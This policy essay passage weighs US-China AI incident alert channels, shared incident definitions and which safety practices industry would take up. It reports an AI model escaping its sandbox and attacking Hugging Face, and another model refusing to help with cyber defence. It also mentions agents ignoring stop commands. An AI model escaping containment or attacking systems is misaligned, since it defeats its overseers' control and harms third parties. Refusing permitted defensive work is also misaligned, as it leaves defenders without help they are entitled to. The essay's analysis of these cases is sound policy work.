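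Incident reporting is contested because governments want information that companies may not want to share. Experts consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw cybersecurity and crisis management as promising areas for cooperation. But governments can pass on only what they know, and developers usually learn of incidents first. A developer that expects its report to reach a rival government has a new reason to report less. An alert system between governments could therefore weaken domestic reporting unless each government makes clear what it will pass on.

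Governments and companies also have to agree on which incidents an alert channel should cover. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's GPT 6.0 escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, after an American model refused to help with cyber defence, according to Asia Society. This is close to the kind of event the channel should cover. But California's category for loss of control includes only cases that cause death or injury, so an escape like this might fall outside it. The Chinese rules cover network incidents in general, and it isn't clear how they would grade this one.

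At the Shanghai conference, participants in a session on AI cooperation proposed a common list of incident types, a common reporting form and agreed thresholds for urgency. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed shared procedures while remaining adversaries. Associations are good at this kind of drafting, and the US-China Business Council asked for a clearer scope for incident reporting in 2016. But a company that dislikes reporting will also ask for clear definitions, hoping they will be narrow. One way to tell whether a proposed definition clarifies the rule or loosens it is to check whether it would have excluded known cases, such as the Hugging Face attack.

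### Would only the easy practices get through?

A sceptic could read the table as a list of ordinary product features. People want to know whether a video is real, and banks don't want software that strangers can hijack, so companies would have worked on both without any concern about AI safety. The practices aimed at preventing catastrophe do worse in every column that matters to a company, so on this view industry would spread the practices that need its help least.

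The sceptic is mostly right, but for AI agents, ordinary product safety overlaps with protection against severe risks. An agent that ignores a command to stop is both a bad product and a small example of losing control. China's draft standard for agents covers emergency stops, logs and human approval because customers and regulators want them, and the same measures would matter if a much more capable agent misbehaved. The sceptic's point holds in full for biological weapons, because no ordinary customer pays a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make one.

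The usual reply is that easy cooperation creates habits and contacts that people can use later for harder things. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a version of this argument about governments, saying they need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Chinese scientists are good evidence for it, since people who met foreign colleagues in 2023 were running a national network by 2025. But they had talked about extreme risks from the start. WANO also began with a hard practice, inspection, and made it easier by keeping it voluntary.

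The evidence from business is less encouraging. Foreign associations kept writing joint letters, as they had in 2009, but used them for more lobbying. Huawei has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation since 2023, and the foundation still does very little on frontier risk. Habits seem to carry over mainly to similar work by the same kind of people.

If that's true, companies and governments that want the contacts should choose an early project based on who would work on it. Labelling brings together lawyers and engineers who know about media files, and they would have little to offer in a conversation about pathogens. Security testing of agents involves people who try to make models misbehave, some of whom also test for dangerous capabilities. Starting there would be harder than starting with labelling, because a test can reveal flaws that neither company wants the other to see, but the contacts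 would be more useful. The companies could begin with models whose weights are already public, which both sides can test without asking for access.
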